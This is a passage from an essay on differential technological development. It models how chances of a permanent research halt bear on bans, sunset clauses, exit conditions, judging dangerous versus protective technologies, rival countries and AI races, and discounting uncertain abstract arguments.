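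*Superintelligence* contains a subtler argument against delay, which Betz (2017) lays out step by step in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. Most people will prepare for a dangerous technology only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier takes longer, because its researchers have less advanced tools, so it gives society more years to prepare. For example, an effort that starts today might take 60 years, and one that starts in 30 years might take 40. The earlier start gives people 20 more years to prepare, but the technology arrives ten years sooner. If c is 2%, this raises the chance that it ever arrives from 25% to 30%.

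The possibility of a halt makes a ban more likely to succeed, because the ban only has to last until research stops. Suppose that a banned technology is already feasible, that the ban has a yearly chance b of failing, and that research has a yearly chance c of stopping for good. The probability that the ban lasts until research stops is then c/(b + c). With b at 1% and c at 0.2%, this is 17%, compared with zero if there is no chance of a halt.

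If people could stop research whenever they chose, the futility argument would fail completely. Governments could let research continue until they saw a danger that no defence could handle, and then stop it. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and the people with the power to stop research might do so for worse reasons. The order of development would still matter, because it would determine which technologies people had to live with afterwards. A world that stopped research after developing good vaccines, clean energy and a way to deflect asteroids would probably last longer than one that stopped before developing them.

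### Keeping a way back

Any kind of halt is less dangerous if people can later start again. In the earlier model of restarts and extinction, if extinction and a restart each have a 0.01% chance of happening per year, half of halts last until humanity dies out. Raising the yearly chance of a restart to 0.1% cuts that share to 9%.

Stores of knowledge would help most after a collapse. They would need to be in many places and contain tools as well as books. But a store that explained how to make a deadly virus would undo a ban that people had good reasons to keep, so its organisers would have to leave such instructions out.

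After a deliberate halt, law rather than technical difficulty would prevent development from resuming. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, so the rule's supporters have to persuade the others again each time. If a ten-year ban had a 90% chance of renewal every decade, it would last about a century on average and have practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years. However, the parties can remove the clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

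An exit condition lifts a restriction when a specified event occurs, such as a successful safety test. It works only if the restriction allows the test and names someone to judge the result. *Technology Speed Limits* favours limits that adapt as people learn about the technology and find ways to reduce its harms. In its model, such limits are the only robustly optimal approach that a regulator would not later want to abandon. A regulator following it would loosen the limit as the evidence improved, whereas a permanent ban would stay until someone overturned it. But a real regulator might be slow to accept good news because it enjoys its power or fears blame.

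Making development easier to resume also makes a halt easier to break. That risk seems worth accepting for a general halt, because a mistaken one would do so much harm. But it makes more sense to keep development hard to resume for something as deadly and dispensable as mirror life.

### Telling dangerous technologies from protective ones

Steering requires someone to judge a technology before it exists. Hiram Maxim, who invented the first fully automatic machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft.

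Nielsen finds that informed people disagree even about technologies they understand fairly well. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but it might make a country more willing to strike first. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack is meant to deter one, though it looks offensive. Even vaccines could help an aggressor that vaccinated its own people before releasing a disease. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while many others regard it as a tool of tyranny.

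Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. People who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance often agree about what would make it safer.

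Judgements don't have to be very reliable to be useful. If mistakes do as much harm as correct decisions do good, a funder who is right 70% of the time achieves 40% of what a perfect one would. But a possible halt makes it worse to delay a technology by mistake. If a government wrongly delays a vaccine technology by 20 years, development may halt in the meantime and people may never get it. Nielsen recommends asking independent evaluators and repeating the assessment regularly, which also gives governments a chance to reverse a mistaken delay.

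### Bundled technologies and rival countries

Another objection is that technologies depend on each other too much for anyone to hold back only the bad ones. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who made this argument in 1955. He thought people could suppress a dangerous technology permanently only by ending technological progress altogether. He added that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade.

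If von Neumann was right, a permanent selective ban is impossible and only a general halt could prevent a dangerous technology. But he was writing about the long run, and differential development needs only a temporary difference in speed. Secrecy has also worked better than he suggested. The United States has kept some patents secret under a 1952 law, including some on enriching uranium with lasers. Sandberg reports that these secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions out of public use, and that they reduced later work on those inventions even after the government lifted the orders.

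Some technologies are easier to develop separately than others. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says that people could probably keep developing life-saving medicine without also pursuing superintelligence. This seems right for the near future, since medical researchers made plenty of progress before they had much AI. It is much less clear whether they could cure ageing without it. Vaccines and engineered viruses are harder to separate, because researchers use many of the same methods to make both.

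Restraint by one country may also help its rivals. Suppose five countries share the work on a dangerous technology equally and would finish it in 20 years. If one stops and the others don't speed up, they need 25 years. With c at 0.2%, this lowers the chance that the technology ever arrives from 96% to 95%. But suppose the country that stopped was the most careful, and its absence raises the chance of disaster if the technology arrives from 10% to 12%. The overall chance of disaster then rises from 9.6% to 11.4%.

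Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how a race could produce such an increase. Developers who fear losing might spend less on safety, refuse to wait for tests and reject controls that make their systems more expensive to run. A delay is therefore much more attractive if it affects all competitors, which is possible when they depend on one supplier, as AI companies depend on ASML's chip-making machines. People in the industry told Nielsen that these machines are surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying them might take well over a decade. A country that speeds up a defence has less reason to worry about rivals, since it usually loses nothing if they use it too, although missile shields are an exception.

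### Acting on abstract arguments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that people should act on detailed, abstract arguments about the far future. In an essay of 2011, he explained why one should not take a very uncertain estimate at face value. Suppose that policies of some type have an average effect of zero, with a typical spread of s around it. If an argument suggests that one of them would have an effect of X, and the typical error of such arguments is e, the best estimate is

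X × s²/(s² + e²)

With s = 1, X = 10 and e = 10, the best estimate is only about 0.1. An argument for expecting ten times the usual benefit should barely change one's mind if its estimate could easily be off by that much.

It is very hard to base policy on c, the yearly chance of a permanent halt, because nobody can measure it and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of 100 or more. It would be foolish to delay a promising drug because c might be 2% rather than 0.02%. But even a government that ignores the long run has to decide what to fund, and its decisions will affect the order in which technologies arrive. Karnofsky later became much more concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and said so publicly in 2016.

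In 2014 he recommended weighing many separate lines of reasoning and limiting the influence of any one of them. Better vaccines do well by this standard because they would save lives even if no halt or engineered pandemic ever came. Seed banks and review dates for restrictions also do well, because farmers already use seed banks and laws can become obsolete. A plan to hold back a technology for thousands of years lacks this independent support, because it makes sense only if a long chain of guesses about the distant future is correct.
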